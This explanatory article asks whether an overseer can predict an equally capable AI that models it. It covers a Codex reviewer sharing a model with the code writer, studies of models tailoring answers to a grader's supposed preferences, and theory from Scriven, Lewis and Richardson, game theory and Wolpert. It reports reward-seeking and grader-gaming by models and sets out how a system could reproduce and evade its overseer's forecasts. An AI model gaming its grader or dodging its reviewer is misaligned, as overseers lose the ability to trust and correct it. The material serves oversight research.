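# Can an overseer predict a system that is as capable as itself and models it?

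## What does it mean to predict a system that models you?

Anyone who must judge, approve, correct or train an AI system would like to know in advance what it will do. When the system is as capable as its overseer and can work out what the overseer expects, the forecast can influence the behaviour it is meant to predict. Philosophers, logicians, game theorists and cyberneticians (who study control and regulation) examined versions of this problem decades before there were AI models to supervise, and some of their results are impossibility theorems. They were mostly thinking about people, abstract machines or players of games, so whether their results apply to AI is a separate question.

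At OpenAI, the coding system Codex writes software, and a Codex reviewer looks for bugs in each proposed change before engineers merge it. According to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), the writer and reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks. By October 2025 the reviewer was checking every change inside OpenAI and more than 100,000 outside changes a day. A writer trying to get a flawed change through could work out what it would flag if it were reviewing. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Trębacz said that the shared model "poses the risk of models avoiding the code reviewer by default".

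OpenAI has no direct measure of whether this happens. As a proxy, Trębacz and colleagues counted how often a reviewer's comment led the author to revise the code. This happened 46% of the time when Codex had written the whole change and 53% of the time when a human had. They take this to suggest that the reviewer remains about as effective on the model's own work. The figures are weak evidence here because a flaw the reviewer misses produces no comment to count.

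There is better evidence that models can represent whoever is grading them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a model in training that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data next to the request suggested that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. The researchers also trained pairs of copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader preferred, then compared the copies' behaviour. Across successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved before any safety training, behaviour depended increasingly on the grader's supposed preferences. Explicit reasoning of this sort seems rare in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports confirmed cases in about 0.01% of sampled Codex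 conversations and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns, though these counts miss any reasoning a model does not write out.

Here, the *overseer* is the person, institution or AI model that must judge, approve, correct or train another system. The *overseen system* is the AI system whose behaviour the overseer is responsible for. In the Codex case, the overseer is the reviewer together with the engineers who rely on it, and the overseen system is the writer.

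### Four tasks that go by the name of prediction

A *point prediction* specifies the exact action the system will take. For a coding model, that could be the exact text of a code change. Few overseers need this much precision, but most of the classic impossibility arguments are about point predictions.

A *correct probability for each action* is a weaker requirement. Suppose an overseer expects a model to skip the tests on 3% of tasks of a certain kind. The forecast is correct if the model skips them on about 3% of those tasks in the long run, even if the overseer can never tell in advance which ones. Similarly, someone who assigns a probability of one half to each side of a fair coin is exactly right, but still calls only half the tosses correctly on average.

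A *forecast of a class of actions* is a prediction that behaviour will fall inside or outside some set, such as "it will not delete files". In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, the philosopher Michael Scriven (1965) pointed out that his own argument against predicting people applies only to the exact option someone picks, and that confidence can rise as a forecast becomes less informative. If a system chooses at random among ten options, an overseer who names the option it will take is right 10% of the time, while one who names an option it will not take is right 90% of the time.

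A looser forecast, which predicts only a class of actions, can still fail. If an overseer forecasts "no deletions", a system that has permission to delete files and wants to prove the overseer wrong can delete one. Limiting the system's available actions makes such a forecast safe. Scriven notes that one can always predict that the chooser will pick something from the list of options. It seems to follow that an overseer who removes the permission to delete files can forecast "no deletions" whatever the system has worked out, as long as the restriction holds. Scriven was writing mainly about human choice, so applying his point to AI is an inference.

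Finally, an overseer can *check an action once the system has proposed it*, as the Codex reviewer does. This requires no forecast of the code, and checking can be easier than predicting. In her talk, Trębacz places possible checks before an action, by reading the model's written reasoning or its internal activations; just as the action is about to happen, with monitors and security rules; and afterwards, before the output becomes part of a larger system. Being modelled is still a difficulty, though, because the overseer relies on something like a class forecast, namely that the system will not find a bad action that looks acceptable to this particular overseer.

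Two lines of AI research focus mainly on checking and training systems, and neither needs point predictions. *Scalable oversight* covers methods meant to let overseers supervise systems on tasks the overseers could not judge unaided. Examples include asking one model to criticise another's output and splitting a hard problem into parts that a person can judge.

*Weak-to-strong supervision* trains a more capable model on labels or judgements from a less capable one, in the hope that the stronger model will do better than the weaker one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a way to study humans supervising superhuman models, with the weak model standing in for the humans.

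Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" in different ways. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses it for the whole problem of aligning models smarter than people and treats weak-to-strong supervision as a proxy for that problem. Burns and colleagues instead distinguish scalable oversight, which improves the supervisor, from weak-to-strong supervision, which tries to get good behaviour out of supervision that stays poor. The definition affects claims about what is already in use. Trębacz presents OpenAI's deployed code review as scalable oversight in practice, while *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. Both can be right if "protocols" means the research designs and excludes ordinary code review done by a model.

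### Equal in what?

"As capable as the overseer" sounds like a single comparison, but at least three things can differ.

The overseer and the system can differ in three ways that affect prediction. The first is computing power, or how much calculation each can finish before it has to act. *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson's reply to Scriven, lists speed, memory, deadlines and fatigue among the limits on calculation. The second is information about the other side, including the data it is reasoning from. The third is timing, or which side can still change course after the other has committed.

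A system can prove a far more capable predictor wrong if it receives the prediction before it acts. Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* describes a box with a red light and a green light. The box takes as input a prediction of which light it will turn on, then turns on the other one. Dorst also imagines an intelligence that knows every law of nature and the complete starting state of a deterministic universe, and can compute without limit. Any prediction this intelligence gives the box will be wrong unless the box breaks, even though the box has almost no computing power.

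In the Codex case, the writer and reviewer have the same underlying abilities, but the order of moves favours the reviewer. It reads the code after the writer has committed to it, so the writer, which is the overseen system, would have to predict the reviewer to slip something past it. Information can favour either side. Trębacz and colleagues note that automated checks during training can use extra facts about the task, while a reviewer in deployment often has to work from an incomplete specification.

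### Announced, secret and reproducible predictions

Someone has to give Dorst's box the prediction. Much depends on whether and how a system can obtain a prediction.

An *announced* prediction reaches the system directly, either in words or through an action. Scriven gives the example of an insurance agent who reads a driver's record and turns down the driver's application for collision cover. The driver can infer from the refusal that the agent thinks another accident is likely, and may then take more care and prove the agent wrong. By the same reasoning (again an inference), an overseer that puts extra monitoring on one folder reveals to the system something about what the overseer expects. Announced predictions can still be accurate in a statistical sense. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate forecasts of social events are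 always efficiently possible, however the forecasts influence the outcome, but this statistical accuracy does not amount to naming each outcome in advance.

A *secret* prediction never reaches the system. Keeping the prediction secret avoids the conflict Dorst derives for the all-knowing intelligence, which arises only if the intelligence makes a prediction, the box receives it and the box works properly. A forecaster who writes "green" on a slip of paper and keeps it in a pocket may well be right.

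A *reproducible* prediction is one that the overseer keeps secret but the system can work out for itself. If the system knows what the overseer knows, and has the time and ability to draw the same conclusions, it can work out the prediction and then do something else. Scriven thought this case much more serious than that of an announced prediction: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." He coined the word *contrapredictive* for a chooser who cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about the other merits of the options. Such a chooser may not be able to work out the prediction, but may still choose at random. In what follows, *contrapredictive system* has a narrower meaning: a system that has this motive and is also able to work out what has been predicted of it, and so does something else.

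An overseer that is a copy of the system it oversees seems especially easy for that system to predict, since the system can simulate the overseer by running its own reasoning. But the simulation can be wrong because the two copies may have different instructions and files. Language models also usually generate text with some randomness, so even an exact copy may not reach the same verdict twice.

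### Matching pennies

Game theory has a simple standard model of two sides that each want to predict the other without being predicted. Two players each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then reveal it. If the pennies match, the first player (the matcher) wins the other's penny. If they differ, the second player (the mismatcher) wins the matcher's penny. The matcher's payoff comes first in each cell.

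| | Mismatcher: heads | Mismatcher: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher: heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Matcher: tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

No fixed choice is stable. If the matcher expects heads, the matcher plays heads. A mismatcher who foresees this plays tails, a matcher who foresees that also plays tails, and the reasoning repeats. If either player moves last and can see the other's penny, that player wins every round.

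The way out of the circle is a *mixed strategy*, a rule that chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. John Nash, in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950), defined mixed strategies as probability distributions over the "pure" strategies, which here are simply heads and tails. Suppose the mismatcher plays heads with probability q. Then the matcher's average winnings are

- from playing heads: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1
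- from playing tails: (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

At q = 0.6 the matcher should play heads every time, which gains 0.2 pennies a round on average. Only q = ½ leaves the matcher nothing to exploit. The same calculation from the other player's side shows that the matcher should also play heads half the time. This pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy while the other's stays the same. It is the only one in this game, and each player's average winnings are zero.

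The mismatcher doesn't need to hide the strategy. A matcher who knows for certain that q = ½ has the correct probability for each action, but still predicts the action correctly only half the time. Scriven objected that a chooser can also falsify percentages, by doing something (100 − r)% of the time when the forecast is r%. When r = 50, this method also gives 50%, so the forecast remains correct. The chooser could still falsify the forecast by playing heads every time, but a matcher who noticed would then win a penny a round.

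Unequal stakes make the point sharper. Let the matcher win 7 pennies instead of 1 when both show heads, and leave every other payoff alone. For the matcher to be indifferent, 8q − 1 must equal 1 − 2q, so the mismatcher now plays heads only one time in five. A matcher who always guesses tails is right 80% of the time, which sounds like good prediction, yet earns 0.6 pennies a round on average, exactly what always guessing heads would earn with a 20% hit rate. If heads stands for a rare harmful action that is very valuable to catch, an overseer's overall accuracy says little about how well the oversight is going. (Reading the game as a model of oversight is an inference.)

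Matching pennies is also a deliberately adversarial model, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. It doesn't describe an assistant that benefits from being understood. Scriven likewise excludes compulsive and rationally benevolent people from his theorem, because they have no overriding wish to prove the predictor wrong.

A system that does want to avoid being predicted can choose at random, or it can work out the prediction and do something else. The second method is better if it is available. With n options, a uniformly random choice limits the predictor to a success rate of 1/n, while working out the prediction and avoiding it would reduce that rate to zero. If a successful surprise is worth u to the system, Scriven puts the gain from using the second method instead of the first at u/n, which is half of u for heads or tails and a tenth of u for ten options. Lewis and Richardson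 insist on distinguishing the two methods. Someone who follows a coin toss is only as unpredictable as the coin, whereas reproducing the prediction is supposed to defeat even a predictor who could foresee every coin toss.

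## Can a system defeat a prediction by working it out first?

Dorst's box turns on its green light when it receives the prediction "red", and its red light when it receives "green". Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, describes the same device as a short computer program that asks the user to predict whether its output will be "true" or "false", then prints the other word. Anyone who can read the code understands the program completely, but still can't type in a correct prediction.

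A little algebra explains why. Let P be the prediction and A the light that comes on, with 0 for red and 1 for green. The wiring makes A = 1 − P, while a correct prediction requires A = P. Both can hold only if P = ½, which matches neither light. Extra knowledge or computing power doesn't help, because no prediction given to the box can be correct. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, notes that the device is easy to predict when somebody else supplies its input, because a bystander who sees "red" go in can expect green.

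An overseer can correctly predict a device like this by keeping the prediction secret from it. Scriven's argument is about predictions that the system can work out for itself, even when the overseer keeps them secret.

### Scriven's argument

A predictor tries to infer, from some body of information, which option a chooser will take. Scriven assumes three things.

1. The chooser picks rationally among two or more options, is physically able to take any of them, and must take one.
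2. The chooser cares more about falsifying the prediction than about the differences between the options. Scriven makes this exact: the value of a surprise must be greater than the gap between the best option and the worst. If one option is worth 5 and the other 3, a surprise must be worth more than 2. Suppose it is worth 3. A chooser whom the predictor expects to take the better option then gets 5 by taking it and 3 + 3 = 6 by switching.
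3. The chooser knows what information the predictor has, and can calculate whatever follows from it about the coming choice before the time to choose.

Suppose the information implies a correct prediction, say that the chooser will take option *m*. The chooser works out that the predictor expects *m*, by the third assumption, and then takes something else, by the second. The prediction is therefore false, which contradicts the supposition. Scriven concludes that the information implies either a false prediction or none. True information cannot imply a false conclusion, so a predictor who knows everything about the chooser cannot derive a prediction from that knowledge.

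One objection is that the first assumption begs the question, because if the predictor really knew everything about a chooser, the chooser would be unable to do otherwise. Scriven answered it with an experiment on himself. Somebody guesses aloud whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and he turns it the other way. Each guess has one chance in two of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have announced. After ten rounds he has defied every guess, and the chance that none of them matched is 1 in 1,024. The experiment shows that he can defy announcements, but he still needs the third assumption to extend the result to secret predictions.

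However many times the predictor reverses its prediction, it must eventually settle on a final one, which the chooser copies and violates. Many people's first response to the argument is that the predictor should work out a prediction and then reverse it, but Lewis and Richardson, who were critics of the argument, thought this response missed its generality.

Adding a second predictor to watch the first is a better idea. According to Scriven, this works unless the chooser also wants to prove the second predictor wrong and knows what that predictor knows. Even then, a chooser with *n* options can be sure of proving at most *n* − 1 predictors wrong. If two predictors of the red and green lights disagree, one of them must be right, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

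Scriven also allows that a predictor can succeed by using a skill or instrument that nobody understands, for as long as the chooser cannot copy it. He advises a predictor who secretly obtains good data about a chooser not to use it until the gain is very large, because the chooser will learn from each use. By inference, an overseer with a hidden monitoring method faces the same choice about when to use it.

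Scriven applied the theorem to computers. He thought the contrary motive would be "a simple matter to program" and equal information would be easy to arrange. The theorem therefore covers an AI system that meets its conditions, but it is not evidence that any existing system does. An overseer can try to make the third condition fail by withholding information or giving the system less time to calculate.

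### How much calculation is enough?

Lewis and Richardson disputed the condition about time. They agreed that a chooser who duplicates a prediction can violate it, but they doubted that the predictor and the chooser, whom they call the *avoider*, could both have enough time to finish their calculations.

If the predictor lacks perfect knowledge of the data and laws, makes mistakes, or can't do enough calculation, its failure shows only that this particular predictor wasn't good enough. The avoider needs the same knowledge and reliability, and must be able to do enough calculation to duplicate the prediction. Scriven states the avoider's requirements but not the predictor's. Lewis and Richardson suggest that this is why it never occurred to him that the two sets of requirements might be impossible to meet together.

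Both sides can have perfect knowledge of each other, but they may not both be able to finish calculating, because each side's calculation is part of what the other has to calculate. The longer the avoider spends on its choice, the more work the predictor must do to foresee it, and the more work the avoider must then duplicate. Scriven's argument works only if both sides can do enough calculation to finish, each given how much the other does. Lewis and Richardson call this the *Compatibility Premise*.

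They illustrate it with two diagrams. Both plot the predictor's available calculation on the vertical axis and the avoider's on the horizontal axis, so each point is one possible contest. One region contains the contests in which the predictor finishes, and another contains those in which the avoider finishes. If the Compatibility Premise is true, the regions overlap at the upper right, where both sides have a lot of calculation available. There the avoider duplicates the prediction and violates it, as Scriven says. If the premise is false, the regions never meet, so at least one side fails to finish in every contest. If only the predictor finishes, the avoider never learns the prediction and the predictor is right. If the predictor doesn't finish, it can only guess, and the avoider escapes unless the guess is lucky.

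In a note, they compare this to an arms race, in which the weapons each country needs depend on what the other has. Some pair of arms levels may satisfy both countries, but there is no guarantee that one exists.

Lewis and Richardson think the premise is easy to accept by accident, because "both can do enough to finish" is ambiguous. It could mean that *for any predictor, some avoider escapes*, which they accept because there could always be an avoider that can calculate enough to duplicate that predictor's work. But it could also mean that *some avoider escapes every predictor*, which they reject. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others. Scriven needed the second claim, because he wanted an avoider whom nobody could predict even in principle.

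Could Scriven simply stipulate an avoider with no limit, who puts off choosing until the duplication is complete? Lewis and Richardson grant that an avoider may have any finite limit, however high, but not that it may have none. If avoiders can be unlimited, predictors can be too. Were either to finish and stop, the other would eventually finish as well, and the Compatibility Premise would be true after all. If the premise is false, both go on calculating forever, and Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle. (Scriven's own text gives the chooser a deadline, so his avoider could be unlimited only in speed.)

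The weak point of their reply is that they never prove the premise false. They say they can find no reason to accept it, and that its conclusion looks like a convincing reason to reject it. That won't persuade someone who finds Scriven's conclusion plausible. There is a stronger case against the premise if the predictor and the avoider are both computer programs, because we can then count the steps each one needs.

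### A program that runs its own predictor

Suppose a predictor is a program that reads the text of any other program and outputs "red" or "green". Someone with a copy of the predictor can build a program to defeat it as follows.

1. Put the predictor inside a new program, and arrange for the new program to have access to its own complete text. (There are standard ways of doing this.)
2. Have the new program run the predictor on that text.
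3. If the predictor answers "red", output green. If it answers "green", output red.

The predictor is wrong about the new program, if it gives an answer at all. Nobody tells the program what the prediction is. The program is only a few lines longer than the predictor and takes slightly longer to run.

This is a *diagonal argument*. The name comes from a table with programs down the side and program texts along the top. The argument reverses the entries on the diagonal, where each program is paired with its own text. Alan Turing used an argument of this kind in 1936 to show that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Dorst explains it using a contrary machine. If a perfect checker existed, someone could build a machine that runs the checker on itself, then runs forever if the checker predicts it will stop and stops if the checker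 predicts it will run forever. The checker would be wrong about that machine, so a perfect checker can't exist.

Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* shows that, for predictors that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit, an avoider needs to be at most a fixed number of bits more complex than the predictor, however large the predictor is. The avoider works out each guess the predictor will make and outputs the opposite digit, so every guess is wrong. Legg measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that does the job.

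This establishes that each predictor has a sequence that defeats it, but not that the same sequence would defeat every other predictor. Lewis and Richardson drew this distinction, and a small example illustrates it. Suppose predictor A guesses 0 first and afterwards guesses that the last digit will repeat. The sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on defeats A, but it is predicted perfectly by predictor B, which guesses 1 first and afterwards guesses that the digit will change. The sequence 0, 0, 0, 0 and so on defeats B, but A predicts it perfectly.

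Legg also proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence generated by a program of up to *n* bits must itself be at least about *n* bits long. A predictor *learns* a sequence if, from some point on, it makes no more mistakes. The bound holds even for predictors with unlimited time, storage and data, so a faster computer wouldn't help. Letting the predictor answer in probabilities doesn't help either, because the sequence can always continue with the digit that the predictor rates less likely, and the predictor then does no better than coin tossing. Similar results hold when the measure of complexity includes running time, because flipping a digit takes almost no computation.

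These results concern the worst case. Legg also shows that a very simple predictor can learn arbitrarily complex sequences if they have the right structure. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence of a billion random digits followed by only 0s. One inference from Legg's result is that a system's complexity alone doesn't make it unpredictable to a simpler overseer. A more worrying inference is that a system able to run its overseer's prediction procedure would need very little extra machinery to defeat it.

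### A contest with a deadline

To see what happens when time is short, suppose the predictor has *p* steps to write down a forecast, the avoider has *a* steps to choose a light, and both use all their steps. Each can read the other's program. Suppose also that setting up a copy of the other program takes 10 steps, running each of its steps takes one, and giving an answer takes one more. A side that runs out of time uses its last step to give a default answer, which for the avoider is green.

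The avoider can copy the predictor to the end and reverse the forecast if

a ≥ p + 11.

The predictor can copy the avoider to the end and read off the choice if

p ≥ a + 11.

Adding the two conditions gives a + p ≥ a + p + 22, which is impossible. No pair of budgets lets both sides finish, so the Compatibility Premise is false for these two programs. The result looks like Lewis and Richardson's diagram for a false premise, with a narrow diagonal strip where neither side finishes.

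| Predictor's steps | Avoider's steps | Who finishes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,011 | Avoider | The forecast is wrong |
| 1,011 | 1,000 | Predictor | The forecast is right |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Neither | One default answer against another |

With equal budgets, neither side wins by copying the other. The forecast is right if the predictor's default is also green and wrong if it is red.

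A clever predictor can do better than this. It reads the avoider's program and sees that the default is green. It also sees that if it does nothing until step 999 and writes "green" at step 1,000, an avoider that copies it step by step will run out of time and fall back on green. Working this out might take 50 steps. The plan succeeds against an avoider that can only copy. But an avoider that recognises the idle waiting can skip over it, find the forecast early and choose red. Two sides with equal numbers of steps can therefore be very unequal if one is better at finding shortcuts through the other's program. (An avoider whose default is a coin toss takes away the predictor's advantage from knowing the default.)

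The range of budgets in which neither side finishes is narrow because copying takes so few steps in this example. If it took ten steps to run each step of the other program, a side would need slightly more than ten times the other's budget to be sure of finishing. A predictor with five times the avoider's budget would still run out of time.

Timing matters as well. A forecast has to come before the action, so if both sides start together and run at the same speed, the avoider gets some extra steps. In the example it needs only 11. The puzzle in Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, has the predictor commit itself at 11:59 to which light will come on at noon, and a minute is a long time for a computer. A predictor can make up for this with a head start, a faster machine or information that the avoider lacks. The overseer of an AI system may have all three. If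 it can run an exact copy of the system on the same inputs, with the same random choices, it can see what the copy does before letting the original act. (This is an inference, and it assumes that the overseer can reproduce the situation exactly.)

The step counts above are for a predictor that works mostly by copying. The *time hierarchy theorem*, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965, rules out a general method of prediction that is much faster. Let *n* be the length of a problem's input and f(n) a time limit that a machine can itself calculate quickly enough. According to the theorem, there are yes-or-no problems that some machine can solve in about f(n) log f(n) steps, but that no machine can solve in a number of steps that grows more slowly than f(n).

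The proof is another diagonal argument, this time with a step limit. A machine takes the text of a program, runs the program on that text until it finishes or reaches the limit, and gives the opposite answer. It therefore disagrees with every program that finishes within the limit. The factor log f(n) accounts for the extra time needed to run another program while counting its steps. On some models of computation, a constant factor is enough.

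So any method that tries to predict the output of every program with a given time limit, in much less time than that limit, must be wrong about some of them. Some programs can still be predicted quickly. If a program counts to a billion and then turns on the green light, a person can predict the result by reading the code.

The time hierarchy theorem doesn't rest on any unproved assumption about which problems are hard, so it still stands after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis says that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve, and many other results in computer science assumed it. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, so those results lost that support.

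### What does the paradox show?

Philosophers call the clash between the contrary box and Dorst's all-knowing intelligence the *paradox of predictability*. They usually set it in a *deterministic* universe, where the laws of nature and the complete state of the universe at one moment fix everything that happens later, so the intelligence should be able to foresee which light will come on. They all agree that the intelligence cannot give the box a correct prediction, but they disagree about why, and about whether this counts as unpredictability.

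According to Takács, Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers argued in 2010 that the paradox requires an *embedded* predictor, meaning one that is part of the same physical universe as the system. The prediction must also reach the system, and the system must act against it. An *external* predictor, outside the universe, would avoid the problem because its prediction would not be one of the causes of what the system does. A real overseer is inside the universe but can get some of the same benefit by keeping its forecasts from influencing the system, much as an astronomer can calculate Jupiter's orbit without noticeably affecting it.

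Victor Gijsbers replied that the prediction needn't reach the system and that the predictor needn't be embedded. According to Takács, Gijsbers argues that the paradox depends on whether the universe can carry out the procedure that produces the prediction. If it can, a system inside the universe can run the procedure and do the opposite of what it predicts, so an external predictor using the same procedure will also fail. Gijsbers thinks the paradox has the same structure as Turing's proof. Rummens answered in 2024 that a prediction is a physical event, such as a record in a computer's memory or a brain state, and that the mathematical construction has no bearing on physical agents.

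Gijsbers seems right that nobody has to reveal the prediction, since a program can get it by running the predictor. But his external predictor fails only if it uses a procedure that the system can carry out in time. A predictor with more computing power can run the system to the end. Some system will still defeat that predictor, but it need not be this one. Rummens's reply is harder to accept as a general point, because ordinary computers are physical and can run a program that does the opposite of what is predicted.

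Takács agrees with Gijsbers and traces the problem to self-prediction. Once a forecast affects the system, the predictor and the system effectively become one system, which has to predict its own forecast. Dzhafarov, reviewing Syrakos's paper, gives a version of the problem in which an all-knowing demon, with nobody else involved, tries to predict whether it will move or stay still in exactly an hour. The demon knows that it can go against whatever it predicts, and it ends up in "predictive paralysis".

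Ismael denies that determinism ever promised a perfect predictor inside the universe. To deduce a future event, the predictor needs the total state of the universe at some moment, including the fact that nothing has been left out. However many facts it collects, the laws allow something further to exist that would change the result. Relativity makes this vivid. Nothing travels faster than light, so something too far away to have affected the predictor yet may still affect the box before it acts. (David Wolpert's theorems place limits on observers inside the universe by a different route.)

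She adds that when the predictor must reveal its forecast, every route from the data to the box's behaviour passes through the forecast. Neither greater speed nor a solution to Turing's halting problem would help, because anyone who could simulate their own decision perfectly could use the result to decide differently. This is a good reply to people who blame the failure of *announced* predictions on too little computing power, but it doesn't apply to Scriven's case, where the system has to calculate the prediction for itself and may not have time.

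Dorst defends another explanation, which Ismael gave in a 2016 book. It starts from *Humeanism*, the view that laws of nature are patterns in everything that ever happens and do not force events to happen. On this view, if the box hasn't yet acted, part of the history that determines the laws is still to come, so a predictor with such a box in its future can't already know the laws. Dorst finds explanations based on imprecise measurement inadequate. Small errors do grow over time, but one could build a box whose lever works anywhere within a certain range and operate it before the errors became large enough to matter.

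The paradox may not need further explanation. Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, argue that it can be resolved without denying that a perfect predictor is possible. They compare it to a story in which someone correctly predicts that you will have eggs for breakfast, but you hear the prediction and therefore don't have eggs. That story is incoherent whether or not the universe is deterministic. Dorst grants that there may be nothing more to say, but would still prefer an explanation if there is one.

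Syrakos goes further and denies that the paradox has any implications for whether deterministic systems are predictable. He imagines a row of five dominoes and a heavy block that fits into either of two slots, one where it props up the last domino and one where it lets the domino fall. Someone must predict what the last domino will do, indicating "it will fall" by putting the block where it props the domino up, and "it will stand" by putting it where the domino can fall. The instruction amounts to placing the block so that the last domino does what that placement prevents. Nobody can follow it, even though the dominoes are completely predictable.

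This is convincing about announced predictions but less so about secret ones, where the predictor does nothing to the system and fails because the system has duplicated the calculation. Syrakos replies separately to those who appeal to Turing that the halting problem is about whether a program will *ever* do something, which may mean waiting forever. You can find a program's state after a million or a trillion steps by running it that far.

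He is right about that, but a prediction that takes as long as the action may arrive too late to be useful. The time hierarchy theorem applies to such finite deadlines. It rules out a fast method that works on every program, but allows slower predictions and shortcuts that work on some programs. An overseer usually deals with one particular system, so the practical question is whether that system can reproduce the overseer's forecast before it has to act.

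## What do Wolpert's theorems rule out?

Scriven and his critics disagreed about whether a system could work out a forecast before it had to act. David Wolpert, of the Santa Fe Institute, proved limits on prediction that don't depend on time or computing power and apply even to a machine that can compute without limit. They also apply to observation, memory and control, which Wolpert treats as the same kind of task as prediction. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert 2007) gives the full proofs. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert 2017) restates them more simply and adds new results.

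Wolpert's theorems rule out a certain kind of guarantee. Some of them become much weaker if the predictor can occasionally be wrong.

### What is an inference device?

Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe, each covering all of space and time. A weather forecaster is part of the universe, so a history includes the question the forecaster considers, the answer they give, and the weather itself.

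An *inference device* is a pair of functions (X, Y) defined on these histories. The *setup function* X describes how the device starts out, including its data and the question it must answer. The *conclusion function* Y gives its answer, 1 for "yes" or −1 for "no". Each answer must occur in at least one history.

Let Γ be the quantity that the device is supposed to infer, such as tomorrow's weather. A *probe* is a yes-or-no question about a single value of Γ, such as "will it rain?" The device *weakly infers* Γ if every probe has a setup that guarantees a correct answer. More exactly, for every value γ that Γ can take, there must be a setup x such that, in every history where X = x,

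- Y = 1 if Γ = γ
- Y = −1 if Γ ≠ γ.

Wolpert's smallest example has only three possible histories.

| History | Setup X | Conclusion Y | Quantity Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 (yes) | 1 |
| b | 2 | −1 (no) | 1 |
| c | 1 | −1 (no) | 2 |

Γ has two values here, so there are two probes. For "is Γ equal to 1?", the device can use setup 1, which leaves histories a and c. It answers "yes" in a, where Γ is 1, and "no" in c, where Γ is 2. Both answers are correct. For "is Γ equal to 2?", it can use setup 2, which leaves only history b. It answers "no" there, which is correct because Γ is 1. Each probe has a setup under which the device always answers correctly, so the device infers Γ.

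In setup 2, the device always answers "no", and it is right only because that setup never occurs together with Γ = 2. This is odd, but Wolpert's definition allows it.

### A question that every device gets wrong

The first theorem shows that every device has some quantity it cannot infer. The proof uses the device's own conclusion, Y, as that quantity. One probe of Y is "is your answer 'no'?" Answering "yes" is wrong because the answer isn't "no", and answering "no" is wrong because it is. A correct answer would require Y = −Y, which neither 1 nor −1 satisfies.

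Wolpert turns this into a question about the future, because it may otherwise look like a play on words. Suppose physics is classical and deterministic, and a computer displays its answer at 11am. Each possible 11am state of the universe in which it displays "yes" leads to a particular state at noon. Before 11am, the computer is asked whether the universe's actual state at noon will be *outside* the set of these noon states. The actual state will be inside the set exactly when the computer displays "yes", so either answer is wrong.

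Storing the correct answer in the computer beforehand doesn't help, and neither does even letting the computer answer after noon. The difficulty is the same as with Dorst's box, where no prediction given to the box could be correct. A second computer could easily answer the question.

Wolpert calls this the first "Laplace's demon" theorem, after Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an all-knowing intellect like the one in Dorst's example. Perhaps Laplace could build a second demon to infer whatever the first one couldn't, then a third, and put an "overseer demon" in charge of choosing the right one for each question. But the overseer demon and all the demons below it together form a single device, and the theorem applies to that device too. (Wolpert's overseer has nothing to do with AI.)

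The theorem doesn't show that any particular quantity is impossible for every device to infer. Wolpert shows that if the possible histories can be numbered one by one, then for any given quantity with three or more possible values, some device infers it. Lewis and Richardson drew a similar distinction between an avoider for each predictor and one avoider for all predictors.

### Two devices that infer each other

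One device infers another if it infers the other's conclusion. Whether two devices can infer each other depends on whether they can be set up independently. Two devices are *setup-distinguishable* if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Two people who choose their questions in separate rooms usually meet this condition.

The second theorem says that no two setup-distinguishable devices can weakly infer each other. Let the devices be (X, Y) and (X′, Y′).

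1. If the first infers the second, it can answer "is Y′ a yes?", so it has a setup that guarantees Y = Y′.
2. If the second infers the first, it can answer "is Y a no?", so it has a setup that guarantees Y′ = −Y.
3. Because the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both of these setups.
4. In that history Y = Y′ = −Y, which is impossible.

Wolpert illustrates the theorem with two people, Bob and Alice. Someone asks Bob whether Alice is about to answer "yes", and asks Alice whether Bob is about to answer something other than "yes". There are four possible outcomes.

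| Bob's answer | Alice's answer | Is Bob right? | Is Alice right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | No |

Exactly one of them is right in every row. Their questions *clash*, because Bob is right only if the two answers are the same and Alice is right only if they differ. This is matching pennies again, but the conflict comes from the questions, so neither of them needs a motive. Scriven's argument, by contrast, depends on a motive to falsify the prediction.

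Two predictors can both be right on other pairs of questions. For example, if each has to say whether the other will answer "yes", both are right whenever they give the same answer.

The theorem allows one side to infer the other. Wolpert shows this with a grid of particles, and the idea works for any two devices. Suppose Bob's setup picks a row and Alice's setup picks a column, and each square is marked "same" or "different" depending on whether their answers match there. Bob infers Alice if one row is marked "same" throughout and another is marked "different" throughout. Every column then crosses both rows and contains both marks. Since no column is all "same" or all "different", Alice can't infer Bob.

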